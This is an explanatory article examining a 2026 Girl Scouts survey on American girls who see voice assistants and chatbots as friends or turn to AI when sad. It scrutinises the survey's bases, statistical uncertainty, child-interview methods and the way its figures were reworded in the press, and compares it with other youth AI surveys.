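# The Girl Scouts survey on girls who see AI devices as friends

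## What did the Girl Scouts survey find?

The Girl Scouts survey is a 2026 poll about how American girls aged 5 to 13 use artificial intelligence (AI), with a second questionnaire for parents of girls that age. Girl Scouts of the USA (2026) announced the results on 12 May, leading with two findings. Among girls who use voice-assisted devices such as Alexa and Siri, 65% said they see them as a friend. Among girls aged 11 to 13, 51% said they had asked AI for help when they felt sad, anxious or lonely.

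Girl Scouts of the USA is a nonprofit youth organisation known to most Americans for selling cookies. It dates from 1912 and had nearly 2 million members in 2024, according to Brunswick Review (2024). The girls surveyed were not necessarily members. The organisation describes them only as U.S. girls and presents the results as describing girls nationwide.

Wakefield Research, a market research firm that specialises in polls for clients who want press coverage, did the fieldwork. (Its website has the line "we know how to turn surveys into stories".) Between 5 and 19 March 2026, the firm sent email invitations and collected answers through two online questionnaires, one for 1,000 parents of girls aged 5 to 13 and the other for 1,000 girls of those ages. It also recruited oversamples of 500 Black girls and 500 Hispanic girls, which are extra respondents added so that each group's answers can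 be analysed separately. An ordinary national sample of 1,000 would contain fewer girls from either group, and percentages from small groups vary more by chance. Finally, the firm weighted the data, counting some answers more than others so that the mix of respondents resembled the national one.

The results appeared in three places. The press release gives the headline numbers and a list of key findings. Gioino (2026), in *Girls say AI is a smarter tutor, a funnier comedian* for the business magazine *Fortune*, adds more results, with breakdowns by age and by parent. An interview with Sarah Keating, a Girl Scouts vice president, on the blog *Parenting Pointers* (2026) adds two more figures. The Girl Scouts' long report on girlhood, *State of the Girl 2026* (2026), draws on Wakefield surveys from 2024 and 2025 and does not include the AI results.

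### Voice assistants, chatbots and companions

The questions covered several kinds of software, and a girl's answer may depend a good deal on which one she had in mind.

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests through a speaker or phone. The survey's term is "voice-assisted devices", and Gioino's examples are Alexa, Siri and Google Home. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech, such as ChatGPT. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a personal relationship such as friendship. The published results combine chatbots and companions in one figure, so it is impossible to tell how many girls were thinking of an app that acts as a friend and how many were thinking of a general chatbot they also use for tasks such as spelling.

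Current chatbots run on large language models. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text until it is good at predicting the next word. The model then generates a reply by repeating that prediction, starting from the conversation so far. Nobody has to write the reply beforehand, so a girl can type that her best friend sat with someone else at lunch and get an answer about that.

Older voice assistants could not do this. They turned speech into text, checked it for a request they could handle (a timer, a song, the weather), and either carried it out or gave a stock reply. Google's *Gemini for Home* calls the company's earlier assistant "a transactional tool, not a collaborative partner".

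That difference was disappearing just as the survey took place. Alexa+, a version of Alexa that runs on large language models, became available to all U.S. customers in February 2026, a month before the girls filled in their questionnaires. Amazon (2026) includes it in a Prime membership at no extra cost and says that customers' conversations with it sometimes last for days because it can remember context. When Amazon (2025) first announced Alexa+, it compared using it to "engaging with an insightful friend". Google is also replacing its old assistant on home speakers and displays with Gemini, its own language model. Apple introduced an entirely new version of Siri on 8 June 2026, according to its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), so girls who talked to Siri in March were using the old one. The 65% therefore includes an unknown mix of girls whose speaker could chat about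 their day and girls whose speaker mostly set timers.

The term "AI" is even broader. Bonnie Barczykowski, the organisation's chief executive since 2023, told Gioino that many families have had voice assistants for so long that they may no longer think of them as AI. She said girls also encounter AI on school devices and in apps, search engines and recommendation systems. A girl who "uses AI every day" might spend an hour writing to ChatGPT or ask a speaker for a song.

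### The results

The 65% who see voice assistants as friends are a share of the girls who use them, not of all girls. If 70 in every 100 girls used voice assistants, for example, about 46 of the 100 would be users who see them as friends. Neither the organisation nor Gioino gives the actual share of users. The table gives each published percentage and, where the sources state it, its base (the group of respondents it is a share of).

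| Result | Share | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| See voice assistants as friends | 65% | Girls who use voice-assisted devices | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| See chatbots or AI companions as friends | 62% | Not stated; probably girls who use them | Gioino |
| Have asked AI for help when feeling down or anxious | 47% | Girls who use AI | Gioino |
| Have asked AI for help when sad, anxious or lonely | 51% | Girls aged 11–13 | Girl Scouts of the USA |
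| Have turned to AI when sad, upset, anxious or lonely | Two-thirds | Girls who see chatbots or companions as friends | Gioino |
| Use AI at least once a day | 51% | Girls | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| Use AI every day, by age | 40%, 56%, 60% | Girls aged 5–7, 8–10, 11–13 | Gioino |
| Think AI is better than their parents at helping with homework | 47% (Black girls: 57%) | Girls | Gioino |
| Prefer AI to their parents for music, show or film recommendations | 50% | Girls | Gioino |
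| Think AI is better at entertaining them when bored | 48% | Girls | Gioino |
| Think AI is better at telling a funny joke | 48% | Girls | Gioino |
| Would turn to AI if a parent seemed too busy to answer | 43% | Girls | Gioino |
| Prefer AI for things they don't want to discuss with a parent | 27% | Girls | *Parenting Pointers* |
| Find it easy to tell whether what AI tells them is real or made up | 61% (ages 11–13: 69%) | Girls | Gioino |
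| Have had teaching in how to judge whether AI information is true | 42% | Girls | Gioino |
| Think their child uses AI at least once a day | 32% (fathers 38%, mothers 28%) | Parents | Gioino |
| Think they are the first person their child looks to for advice | 92% | Parents | *Parenting Pointers* |
| Think their child probably asks chatbots for personal guidance at least occasionally | 44% | Parents | Gioino |
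| Do not feel equipped to teach safe use of AI | 56% | Parents | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| Use AI themselves | 76% (fathers 86%, mothers 68%) | Parents | Gioino |
| Are uncomfortable with AI giving children mental health advice | 54% | Parents | Girl Scouts of the USA |
| Are open to such advice but sceptical | 35% | Parents | Gioino |
| Worry that their child cannot reliably tell fact from fiction when using AI | 71% | Parents | Girl Scouts of the USA |
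| Think AI can benefit their child in some way | 82% | Parents | Gioino |
| See homework help as a benefit | 53% (Hispanic parents: 61%) | Parents | Gioino |

Some of these figures are easy to confuse because 51% and 47% each appear twice. Half of all the girls use AI daily, and half of the oldest group have asked it for help when feeling low. The wording of the press release is also confusing because the headline refers to "AI-assisted devices" and the text below it to "voice-assisted devices".

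The two headline numbers also measure different things: how girls see a device (65%) and whether they have ever gone to AI for comfort (51%). The release links them with the words "That reliance grows with age", as if the second figure were the first one measured again in older girls. The closest available age comparison on comfort is between the 51%, which covers ages 11 to 13, and the 47% that Gioino reports for all girls who use AI. That four-point difference is much smaller than the release suggests, and separate figures for the younger groups are missing.

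Two in five girls aged 5 to 7 say they use AI every day. The share is 16 percentage points higher among girls aged 8 to 10, but rises by only 4 more points after that.

Two-thirds of girls who see chatbots as friends have confided in AI, compared with 47% of all girls who use AI. The gap between them and the remaining girls must be larger, because the 47% includes girls who see chatbots as friends. If the 62% who see chatbots as friends and the 47% who have confided are both shares of girls who use AI, which the sources do not confirm, then about 41% of users belong to both groups. That leaves about 6% who have confided but don't see chatbots as friends, or roughly one in seven of the girls who don't see them that way. Seeing chatbots as friends and confiding in them therefore seem closely linked, but a single survey cannot establish which comes first.

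About half the girls rated AI better than their parents for homework, recommendations, jokes and relieving boredom. Black girls were ten points more likely than girls overall to put AI ahead on homework. The shares were smaller on two more personal questions, about turning to AI when a parent seems too busy (43%) and about subjects a girl would rather keep from her parents (27%). Sources word the first of these differently. In Gioino's article, girls say they *would* turn to AI if a parent seemed too busy, while in Keating's interview with *Parenting Pointers* they say they *do*. Seeing the survey question would help establish whether the 43% describes a prediction or a habit.

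Keating also gives the 47% as a share of "the surveyed girls" and describes it in the present tense, as something girls do when they feel sad or anxious. Gioino's version is narrower: among girls who use AI, it counts those who have asked it for such help, which would include a girl who asked only once.

Parents underestimate daily use of AI. Only 32% think their child uses it every day, while 51% of girls say they do. Fathers' estimates were a little closer than mothers', and fathers also use AI more themselves. The organisation calls the difference between parents' and girls' answers a perception gap, but it does not state in its description of the method whether the parents and girls came from the same families. Parents look better informed about personal matters. 44% think it likely that their child at least occasionally asks a chatbot for personal guidance, close to the 47% of AI-using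 girls who have asked for help when feeling low. The two questions are not identical, but the figures do not suggest that parents are unaware of this use.

Keating still sees a gap here too, and contrasts the 47% with the 92% of parents who think they are the first person their child looks to for advice. Both figures can be true, because a girl may go to her mother first but use a chatbot late at night, or ask a chatbot about one subject that she doesn't take to her mother.

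Parents have mixed views of AI. 82% think it can benefit their child, and 53% name homework help as a benefit. But 54% are uncomfortable with AI giving mental health advice, and another 35% are sceptical but open to the idea. More than half do not feel able to teach their child to use AI safely, even though three-quarters use it themselves.

Six in ten girls say they find it easy to tell whether information from AI is real, and the oldest girls are the most confident. Only 42% have ever been taught how to check. The survey did not test whether the girls could tell a true answer from an invented one, so it can't show whether the 71% of parents who worry about this are right.

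### How the organisation interprets the results

Barczykowski attributes the results to something like loneliness. "This research tells us that girls are looking for connection wherever they can," she said in the statement Girl Scouts of the USA released with the results. She thinks technology can be useful but cannot replace a supportive community, and she says her own organisation offers girls a troop leader and friends.

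Keating went further, telling *Parenting Pointers* that many girls use AI because they feel "they have no other option", and citing the 43% and the 27% as evidence. Those figures only weakly support her claim. A girl who asks a chatbot because her father is on the phone could wait and ask him, and a girl who keeps a subject from her parents is choosing to do so, as children did long before chatbots existed.

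The organisation's earlier surveys give better support for the general idea. In 2024 results reprinted in Girl Scouts' 2026 report, nearly seven in ten girls aged 5 to 13 said they felt lonely, rising from 64% at ages 5 to 7 to 73% at 11 to 13. Results from December 2025 fit the busy parent fairly well: 52% of girls aged 5 to 7, and 64% of those aged 8 to 10, said they had trouble getting a parent's attention because the parent was on a phone. The same report argues that girls who turn to screens "are choosing what is available, not always what they prefer", and notes that 65% would rather be creative than be on a screen. If that is right, AI is filling time and attention that people have left free. But these surveys covered different girls in different years, and the published AI results do not show whether the lonely girls are the ones who see the speaker as a friend.

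The release refers to "fast-growing reliance" and a "widening gap" between girls and their parents, but the results published in March 2026 include no earlier figures to show either change. Barczykowski was more measured when she spoke to Gioino. She said the comparisons with parents were "less about 'replacing' parents" than about where girls find AI useful, engaging or responsive. She said AI was already part of many girls' everyday lives, for schoolwork, entertainment and "sometimes for advice and emotional support". The word "sometimes" fairly describes what the girls reported, and the release could have been similarly qualified.

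The organisation's advice to parents includes presenting AI as a tool and not as a trusted friend. It also recommends its own programmes, such as a Mental Wellness patch and digital literacy activities.

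## How far can the survey's numbers be trusted?

The 65% covers only girls who use voice assistants. The share of all American girls who see one as a friend depends on how many use one, and Girl Scouts of the USA has not published that figure. The share would be about 33% if half of girls use one (65% of 50%) and 52% if 80% do.

The 47% figure for asking AI for help when feeling down or anxious covers only girls who use AI, according to Gioino. Since 51% of girls use AI every day, the share of all girls who have asked for such help could be anywhere from 24% (if only the daily users ever use AI) to 47% (if every girl does).

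The organisation presents the 51% for ages 11 to 13 as a share of all girls that age. But if it comes from the same question as the 47%, it may also leave out girls who don't use AI. Since 60% of girls aged 11 to 13 use AI daily, the share of the whole age group would then be between 31% and 51%. Many children don't use chatbots. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that just under half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion.

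### Does reliance grow with age?

The two headline figures measure different things, so they can't show that "reliance grows with age", as the organisation's press release claims. To show that older girls are more likely to see a device as a friend, the organisation would need the share who do in each age group, which neither it nor Gioino gives.

The age gap in seeking comfort from AI can be roughly estimated. The three age groups (5–7, 8–10 and 11–13) seem to be about equal in size, because their rates of daily use average 52%, close to the published 51% for all girls. If the groups are equal, an overall rate of 47% and a rate of 51% among the oldest girls imply a combined rate of (3 × 47 − 51) ÷ 2, or 45%, for the two younger groups. The oldest girls are therefore about six points more likely than the younger ones to have asked AI for help.

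A gap that small could be due to chance. Any random sample will include a few too many girls of one kind, and the standard error measures how far this typically moves a percentage from its true value. For a percentage *p* from a random sample of *n* people, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 2.7 points for the roughly 333 girls aged 11 to 13 and 1.9 points for the roughly 667 younger girls. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.3 points.

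Statisticians usually call a gap larger than chance if it is more than about twice its standard error. Chance alone produces a gap that large only about 5% of the time. The estimated gap here is 6 points, which falls short of the 6.6-point threshold. The table applies the same test to other comparisons, treating each group as a separate random sample.

| Comparison | Gap | Threshold | Larger than chance? |
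|---|---|---|---|
| Asked AI for help: ages 11–13 (51%) and younger girls (about 45%) | 6 points | 6.6 points | No, but close |
| Daily use: ages 8–10 (56%) and 5–7 (40%) | 16 points | 7.5 points | Yes |
| Daily use: ages 11–13 (60%) and 8–10 (56%) | 4 points | 7.5 points | No |
| AI better than parents at homework help: Black girls (57%) and all girls (47%) | 10 points | 5.3 points | Yes |
| Daily use: girls' answers (51%) and parents' estimates (32%) | 19 points | 4.2 points | Yes |

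Daily use clearly rises with age, but only the increase between the youngest girls and those aged 8 to 10 can be distinguished from chance. The organisation's figures would have supported a claim that *use* grows with age.

The six-point gap is more uncertain than the table suggests. The percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so each could be off by up to half a point, and the real gap could be anything from 4.5 to 7.5 points. The 47% is also a share of only the girls who use AI, and results from a smaller group are more affected by chance. If only half the girls use AI, the groups shrink to about 167 and 333, and the threshold rises to 9.3 points.

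Weighting also adds error. If one girl's answer counts twice, any chance error from picking her rather than another girl counts twice too. Suppose the main sample of 1,000 had 140 Black girls, 260 Hispanic girls and 600 others, and Wakefield Research then added 500 Black and 500 Hispanic girls. To restore the original mix, each Black girl's answer would need a weight of 0.44, each Hispanic girl's 0.68 and each other girl's 2. These 2,000 girls would then give only as much precision as a random sample of about 1,390, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights.

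That is still more than 1,000. If the published percentages include the extra girls, the threshold for the age gap would fall to about 5.6 points, and the gap would just pass it. If a quarter of girls don't use AI, the gap would again fall below the threshold. The organisation does not say whether the percentages include the extra girls, and the number of extra girls is a little unclear. For an earlier Wakefield survey, Girl Scouts of the USA (2025) described an oversample "to a total sample size of 500" in each group, which means adding only enough girls to reach 500. The 2026 wording reads as 500 more in each group. With the illustrative mix above, the first method would give a total of about 1,600 girls and the second about 2,000.

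So older girls may well be somewhat more likely to ask AI for comfort, but the published figures can't settle it.

### Do girls who see chatbots as friends confide more?

The link between seeing chatbots as friends and confiding in them is better supported. If all the percentages are shares of girls who use AI, two-thirds of those who see chatbots as friends have asked one for help when they felt bad, compared with about 15% of the others.

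However, the 62% who see chatbots as friends may be a share only of girls who use chatbots or companions, while the 47% who have asked for help are a share of girls who use any AI, some of whom might only talk to Alexa. If 60% of AI users use chatbots or companions, then only 37 of every 100 AI users see chatbots as friends. About 25 of those 37 have asked for help, as have 22 of the other 63, or 35%. Girls who see chatbots as friends would then be about twice as likely as other AI users to have asked for help, rather than four times as likely.

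The 62% could also be a share of all girls, but this is hard to fit with the other figures. Two-thirds of 62% is 41% of all girls. If these girls make up no more than 47% of AI users, at least 88% of all girls would have to use AI.

Whichever base is right, the figure for the other girls must be below the overall 47%, unless the two questions differed. Gioino describes one as about feeling "sad, upset, anxious, or lonely" and the other as about feeling "down or anxious". A longer list of feelings will apply to more girls, so if the girls answered two different questions, some of the gap comes from the wording.

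### Who answered the questions?

The survey is good in several ways. Results for all 1,000 girls have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the oversamples and weighting are good practice. Most importantly, Wakefield Research asked girls directly. A survey of parents alone would have put daily use at 32%, and parents can hardly report a conversation their daughter had with a chatbot in her bedroom.

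A margin of error assumes a random sample, but Wakefield Research sent its invitations by email. The organisation doesn't say where the addresses came from. Few five-year-olds have an email address, so most of the invitations presumably went to parents, perhaps ones who had signed up to take online surveys. Those parents may be more comfortable with technology than others, and their daughters may use more AI.

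Weighting only partly corrects for differences between the families who took part and those who didn't. In its 2026 report on girlhood, Girl Scouts says that it balanced the samples in its earlier surveys by age, race or ethnicity, and socioeconomic background, but its description of the AI survey refers only to "national representation". Balancing a sample by demographics can produce the right number of Hispanic nine-year-olds, but their parents could still like gadgets more than other Hispanic parents do.

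A girl of five or six also needs somebody to read the questions to her, probably the parent who got the email. The survey found that 27% of girls prefer AI for things they don't want to discuss with a parent, but a girl may not want to admit this to a parent who is reading her the questions. The 27% may well be too low for that reason, and so may the figures on asking AI for help when sad.

A parent can also change a child's answer without meaning to. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, researchers had preschoolers guess which of two cups hid a sticker. The children tended to switch cups when an adult who knew the answer asked a neutral follow-up question, presumably because they took the question as a hint that they were wrong. A girl who says Alexa is her friend could easily change her answer too if a parent asks, "Is she?"

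### Can a five-year-old answer them?

Psychologists have tested whether small children just say yes to adults, and the results are fairly reassuring for girls as old as those in the survey.

Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013), in *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, tested 120 children aged 2 to 5 in their first experiment. An experimenter would do something simple, such as roll a ball, and then ask in separate questions whether she had rolled it, bounced it or "twirenoed" it, a made-up verb. Two-year-olds tended to say yes to all three questions. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias on the questions they could understand, but tended to say no to the nonsense one. Fritzley and Lee (2003), in *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?*, had already found the same pattern at those ages in four experiments with questions about objects.

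The youngest girls in the survey were five. If some of them didn't understand a question, these experiments suggest that they would tend to say "no", which would make the 65% too low. Trouble remembering may also make it too low. When Fritzley and colleagues asked a second group of children the same questions again a week later, the four- and five-year-olds said "no" more often, even to sensible questions if the action had been odd, such as kicking a toothbrush. A girl asked whether she ever went to AI for help when she was sad may need to think back over months.

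Other experiments found that the wording of a question affects children's answers. Mehrani and Peterson (2017), in *Interviewing preschoolers*, asked 177 Iranian children aged 2 to 6 positively and negatively phrased questions about eight household objects. The children tended to answer the way the question suggested. Behzadnia and Mehrani Rad, in *Young children's activity involvement and responses to yes/no questions*, reported a similar tendency in 107 preschoolers, some of them five or six years old, who answered questions about a colouring activity. The same six-year-olds could therefore give quite different answers to "Is Alexa your friend?" and "Alexa isn't really your friend, is she?"

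A more basic problem is that a child can answer a question without having a view on it. Waterman, Blades and Spencer explain in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (2001) that an adult would find the title question absurd (a jumper is a sweater), while children often just answer it. In their earlier experiments, reported in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?* (2000), children aged 5 to 8 tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsensical yes-or-no questions but only a small proportion of the nonsensical open ones. Three weeks later the same children could nearly always pick out which questions were silly, so they had not simply misunderstood them.

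A six-year-old may never have thought about whether a smart speaker is a friend before taking the survey. If she picks yes, her answer counts the same as that of a girl who says goodnight to Alexa every evening. An open question, such as "What is Alexa?", would better tell the two girls apart.

A "not sure" option would help too, although children may not use it. In the first experiment by Fritzley and colleagues, the experimenter told the children three times that they could say "I don't know", but they did so in only 1.6% of their answers. Adults said it in response to 43% of the nonsense questions. Instructions can still help. In *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, Waterman and Blades (2011) found that instructions before an interview led the younger of their six- and eight-year-olds to say it more often when they should, without reducing their correct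 answers to other questions. The organisation does not say whether the girls had that option or heard such instructions.

If girls aged 5 to 7 made up a third of those who use voice assistants, and every one of them said yes without thinking, about 48% of the users aged 8 to 13 would still have to see the device as a friend for the headline figure to reach 65%. The youngest girls' answers don't affect the 51% who have asked for comfort, because that figure covers only ages 11 to 13.

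Girls who say yes to everything could also create a false link between friendship and confiding. If the other girls' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 38% of AI users would have to say yes automatically to produce the whole pattern. But only 27% prefer AI for private subjects, which suggests that fewer than 38% answer this way, provided Wakefield Research asked the same girls about this preference as a yes-or-no question.

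### Are parents really missing so much?

The gap between the 51% of girls who say they use AI daily and the 32% of parents who think their daughter does is much too large to be due to chance. But it may not measure how much of their daughters' AI use parents miss, because girls and parents may have counted different things as using AI.

Barczykowski herself suggested to Gioino that many families no longer register voice assistants as AI. If a girl counts asking Alexa for a song as using AI and her father counts only ChatGPT, they can give different answers about the same behaviour. The entire gap could be explained if only 19 in every 100 girls used a speaker as their sole daily AI and had parents who didn't count it. If the girls' questionnaire listed Alexa and Siri as examples of AI and the parents' didn't, the organisation would have accidentally created the gap through the survey's design.

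The gap between the girls' and parents' answers may also have more ordinary explanations. Parents don't see what happens on a school laptop. If they could answer "not sure", the 32% leaves out those who did, and those parents didn't know rather than being wrong. A six-year-old may have only a loose idea of what "every day" means. But the parents' figure might be too low for the reason the organisation gives. The fairest test would give each girl and her own parent the same list of devices and apps, then compare their answers.

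### What did the organisation choose to ask and publish?

The full questionnaire would resolve many of these doubts, but the organisation has released its results with only a short note on method. A question's wording can change what a percentage means. Girl Scouts reports that 65% of girls "would rather be creative" than engage with screens (a separate finding from the 65% about voice assistants). In Motherly's *My daughter wishes smartphones didn't exist*, a journalist describes asking Keating how that question was worded. Girls had chosen the activities they enjoyed more than watching TV or using a device, from a list that included "none of the above". So a girl may enjoy painting more than television and still want to watch television after school.

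Girls might have answered the friendship question by saying yes or no, by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, or by picking "friend" from a list that also included "toy", "helper" and "machine". The 65 per cent result would be more striking if they chose "friend" over "helper" than if they only had to agree with a statement.

The organisation also has an interest in the survey's results. It runs a programme in which girls make friends, and the press release presents that programme as a response to girls looking for connection in machines. Its publicity often links findings about girls' problems to its own work. When Girl Scouts of the USA (2024) announced that most girls feel lonely, it called its own programming "more important today than ever". In April 2026 it reported that 54% of girls find the idea of growing up scary, and named Girl Scout volunteers among the adults who could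 help. The 2026 report on girlhood includes a direct appeal to funders for money.

The numbers could still be accurate. Wakefield, an outside firm, collected the answers, and the organisation published some results that make AI look good, such as the 82% of parents who see a benefit. The organisation's interests are also mixed, since Google, which makes one of the voice assistants, supports a Girl Scouts curriculum on internet safety. A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in which questions it asks, which answers it leads with and which it leaves out. For example, Wakefield may have unpublished figures on friendship by age, which would either support or undermine the sentence about growing reliance.

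The published figures also contain mistakes. The 2026 report gives 52% as the share of girls *aged 5 to 7* who have trouble getting a parent's attention because the parent is on a phone. In the 2025 press release, 52% is the figure for all girls aged 5 to 13. A fact sheet on that survey, which *Parenting Pointers* reprinted, gives 44% for the youngest group. The fact sheet and the press release also give different dates for the survey, 19 March to 3 June 2025 in one and 3 to 16 June in the other. These errors don't affect the AI results, but they are a reason to check any figure for one age group against the original release.

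### How did the wording change as the story spread?

Girls said they "have asked" AI for help, but the opening sentence of the May 2026 release describes them as "turning to it for companionship when they feel alone". Turning to something suggests a habit, and companionship is not the same as help. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before a spelling test has asked for help when anxious, but she may not have wanted company. The version that Girl Scouts of the USA sent out through a news wire adds, under the headline, that "many turn to AI for connection and support" as they get older. Keating's interview with *Parenting Pointers* then presented the 47% figure as a share of all the girls surveyed, when it was a share of those who use AI.

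The description of the device also changed, starting with the organisation's own headline, which used "AI-Assisted Devices". The Christian family organisation HomeWord ran an excerpt from a *Parents* magazine article under the title *Many Young Girls Now View AI as a Friend, New Survey Finds*. The line below the title gives the correct base, but anyone who reads only the title will probably picture a girl typing to a chatbot. The excerpt also gives the share of parents who find AI helpful as 81%, while the release gives 82%.

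Shorter summaries left out more detail about which girls the survey's figures describe. AllMind, a site that analyses news for its effect on markets, gave the 65% as a share of "AI-using girls", a group that includes girls who use a chatbot at school but have no speaker at home. PulseAugur's *Girls find AI smarter, funnier, and more helpful than parents, survey shows*, a summary written by one of Google's language models, did not limit the finding to users at all. It describes "a significant majority of girls aged 5-13" who see voice assistants and chatbots as friends and often turn to them for emotional support. For a majority of all girls to see voice assistants as friends, at least about 77% of girls would have to use one.

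## Do other surveys find the same?

Other surveys of young Americans found much less daily AI use than Girl Scouts of the USA reported, and fewer young people who see a chatbot as a friend. None used the same questions with girls of the same ages, so part of the difference comes from the questions and the respondents. The surveys that included boys found that boys were at least as attached to AI as girls were.

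### How many children use AI?

The best comparison is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for safer technology. For the report, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 online from 18 to 26 March 2026, starting the day before Wakefield Research finished its work for the Girl Scouts.

SSRS first showed the children a definition of AI with examples: chatbots, the AI summaries in search results, image and video generators, learning tools and writing assistants. The list did not include voice assistants. SSRS then asked the children how often they "use or interact with any type of AI".

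In Common Sense Media's survey, 81% of children aged 9 to 12 said they used AI at least occasionally, but only 17% used it daily and another 27% weekly. The Girl Scouts survey found daily use among 56% of girls aged 8 to 10 and 60% of those aged 11 to 13. That would make about 58% for ages 9 to 12, more than three times Common Sense Media's figure. Chance can't explain a difference that large, and neither can the absence of boys from the Girl Scouts survey, since Common Sense Media found similar rates of use in both sexes.

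Voice assistants are the most likely explanation for the difference. The children in the Common Sense Media survey don't seem to have had them in mind, since only 1% named one such as Alexa or Siri when SSRS asked which AI tool they used most. If Wakefield's questionnaire counted voice assistants as AI, it would have picked up many more daily users.

Two older surveys help to estimate how many. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* surveyed 3,054 parents of children aged 12 and under from 13 to 26 May 2025 and asked what their child ever used, as far as they knew. Pew's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* gives the results by age.

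| Child's age | Uses a voice assistant | Uses an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 36% | 3% |
| 8–10 | 46% | 7% |
| 11–12 | 53% | 15% |

The other survey comes from the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital. For *Use of Voice Assistants and Generative AI by Children and Families*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,447 parents between 18 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Each had a child aged 3 to 12 who used a voice assistant. Of these children, 48% talked to one on a smartphone at least once a day, and 45% did so on a smart speaker.

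Common Sense Media found that 17 of every 100 girls aged 9 to 12 use AI daily, not counting voice assistants. If half of the other 83 use a voice assistant, and half of those use it daily, that adds about 21 girls, for a total of 38. If two-thirds of them use it daily, the total is only about 45. To reach 58, nearly every girl who uses a voice assistant would have to use it daily.

Voice assistants could therefore explain half the gap or somewhat more. Some girls may also have counted recommendation systems, which Barczykowski mentioned to Gioino as AI that girls come across without looking for it. The parents Pew surveyed may have missed some of their children's AI use, and they answered ten months before the girls did.

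How the pollsters found their respondents probably matters too. SSRS reached the children through parents on its standing panel, which it recruits mainly by drawing home addresses at random. This makes it harder for families who love gadgets to be overrepresented. Most people still decline, and SSRS puts the response rate at 4%, counting those who never joined the panel. But the method is better than using an email list of unknown origin.

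The two surveys of parents show how much samples can differ. Bickham and colleagues used a commercial online survey platform, and more than half of their parents said the child had used generative AI such as ChatGPT. Pew drew on standing panels more than a year later. Among its parents of children aged 5 to 12, only 8% said their child used a chatbot, while about 44% said their child used a voice assistant. Even if all the chatbot users in Pew's survey also used voice assistants, they would make up fewer than one in five of the voice assistant users. The questions differed somewhat, since generative AI includes image generators, and Bickham and colleagues asked parents about whichever child used voice assistants most. Still, the earlier survey's figure was about three times as high, when one would expect it to be lower, which suggests that its families were unusually keen on technology. The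 Girl Scouts' families may have been too.

The figure for the youngest girls is the hardest to match with other surveys. Girl Scouts of the USA reported that 40% of girls aged 5 to 7 use AI every day. Parents surveyed by Pew said that 36% of children that age *ever* use a voice assistant and 3% ever use a chatbot. Even if no child used both and every user did so daily, the total would be 39%.

### Use in free time

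Common Sense Media published a second survey on 27 October 2026, its regular census of how young people use media. The sample was again national, with 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, but this time the questions on AI were about chatbots and companions. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), by Common Sense Media's AI research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. It also found that 26% of tweens and 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly. Those who had used it the day before the survey spent about an hour on it that day, whatever their age.

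In the March survey, by contrast, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot and 44% used some kind of AI at least weekly. The October figures are probably lower because they cover free time only, which would exclude a girl who uses a chatbot only in class. The Institute says that 65% of all the young people, and 77% of the teenagers, had ever used AI in their free time. If ages 9 to 17 were equally represented, the figure for tweens would be 50%, close to the "nearly half" in its headline finding.

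So 26% weekly and 51% daily can both be correct. A girl might ask Alexa for a song every morning and read AI summaries when she searches for something at school, but never open ChatGPT at home. The Girl Scouts survey might count her as a daily user, while Common Sense Media's October census would count her as a non-user.

Surveys of teenagers agree much more closely. Common Sense Media found in March that 29% of those aged 13 to 17 used AI daily. Pew reported in December 2025 that 28% used chatbots daily and 64% had tried one, according to a summary by the news aggregator Ground News. If 60% of girls aged 11 to 13 use AI daily by the same definition, their daily use would have to fall by about half during their teens, but every survey that compares ages finds that it rises with age.

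Pew's figures also help estimate what share of girls use a voice assistant, which the 65% headline leaves out. If the rates parents reported apply to girls, and the rate for ages 11 to 12 also holds at 13, about 45% of girls aged 5 to 13 use one. The 65% of those users who see it as a friend would then be about 29% of all girls in that age range. That estimate is low if parents overlook some use, but it is well below half.

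The other surveys support the Girl Scouts survey on one point, that parents probably miss a good deal of their children's chatbot use. Parents told Pew in 2025 that 15% of children aged 11 to 12 used chatbots, while 55% of 11-year-olds told Common Sense Media in 2026 that they had used one. Part of the gap may be because the surveys covered different families and chatbots spread quickly between them.

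### How many call it a friend?

The closest question to the Girl Scouts' one about friendship appears in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026). Between 13 November and 31 December 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 1,010 Americans aged 13 to 17, along with teenagers in Brazil and France, and asked how far they agreed that chatbots "can serve as a friend". All of them had used an AI chatbot and belonged to a commercial survey network.

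In the United States, 38% agreed, compared with 48% in Brazil and 21% in France. The Girl Scouts' figure for chatbots and companions is 62%.

The Lab's wording should have been easier to agree with, because a boy can think a chatbot could be a friend to somebody without seeing his own as one. But the Lab's respondents were older than the girls in the Girl Scouts survey, and age may explain much of the difference. A figure for girls aged 11 to 13 would have made the comparison fairer.

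The Lab also asked about the chatbot each teenager used most. Among Americans, 49% of daily chatbot users agreed that they had "developed a close relationship" with that chatbot, compared with 17% of those who used chatbots less often. Weighted by group size, that is about 29% of everyone who had used a chatbot in the previous three months. The sample came from young people who had signed up to take surveys.

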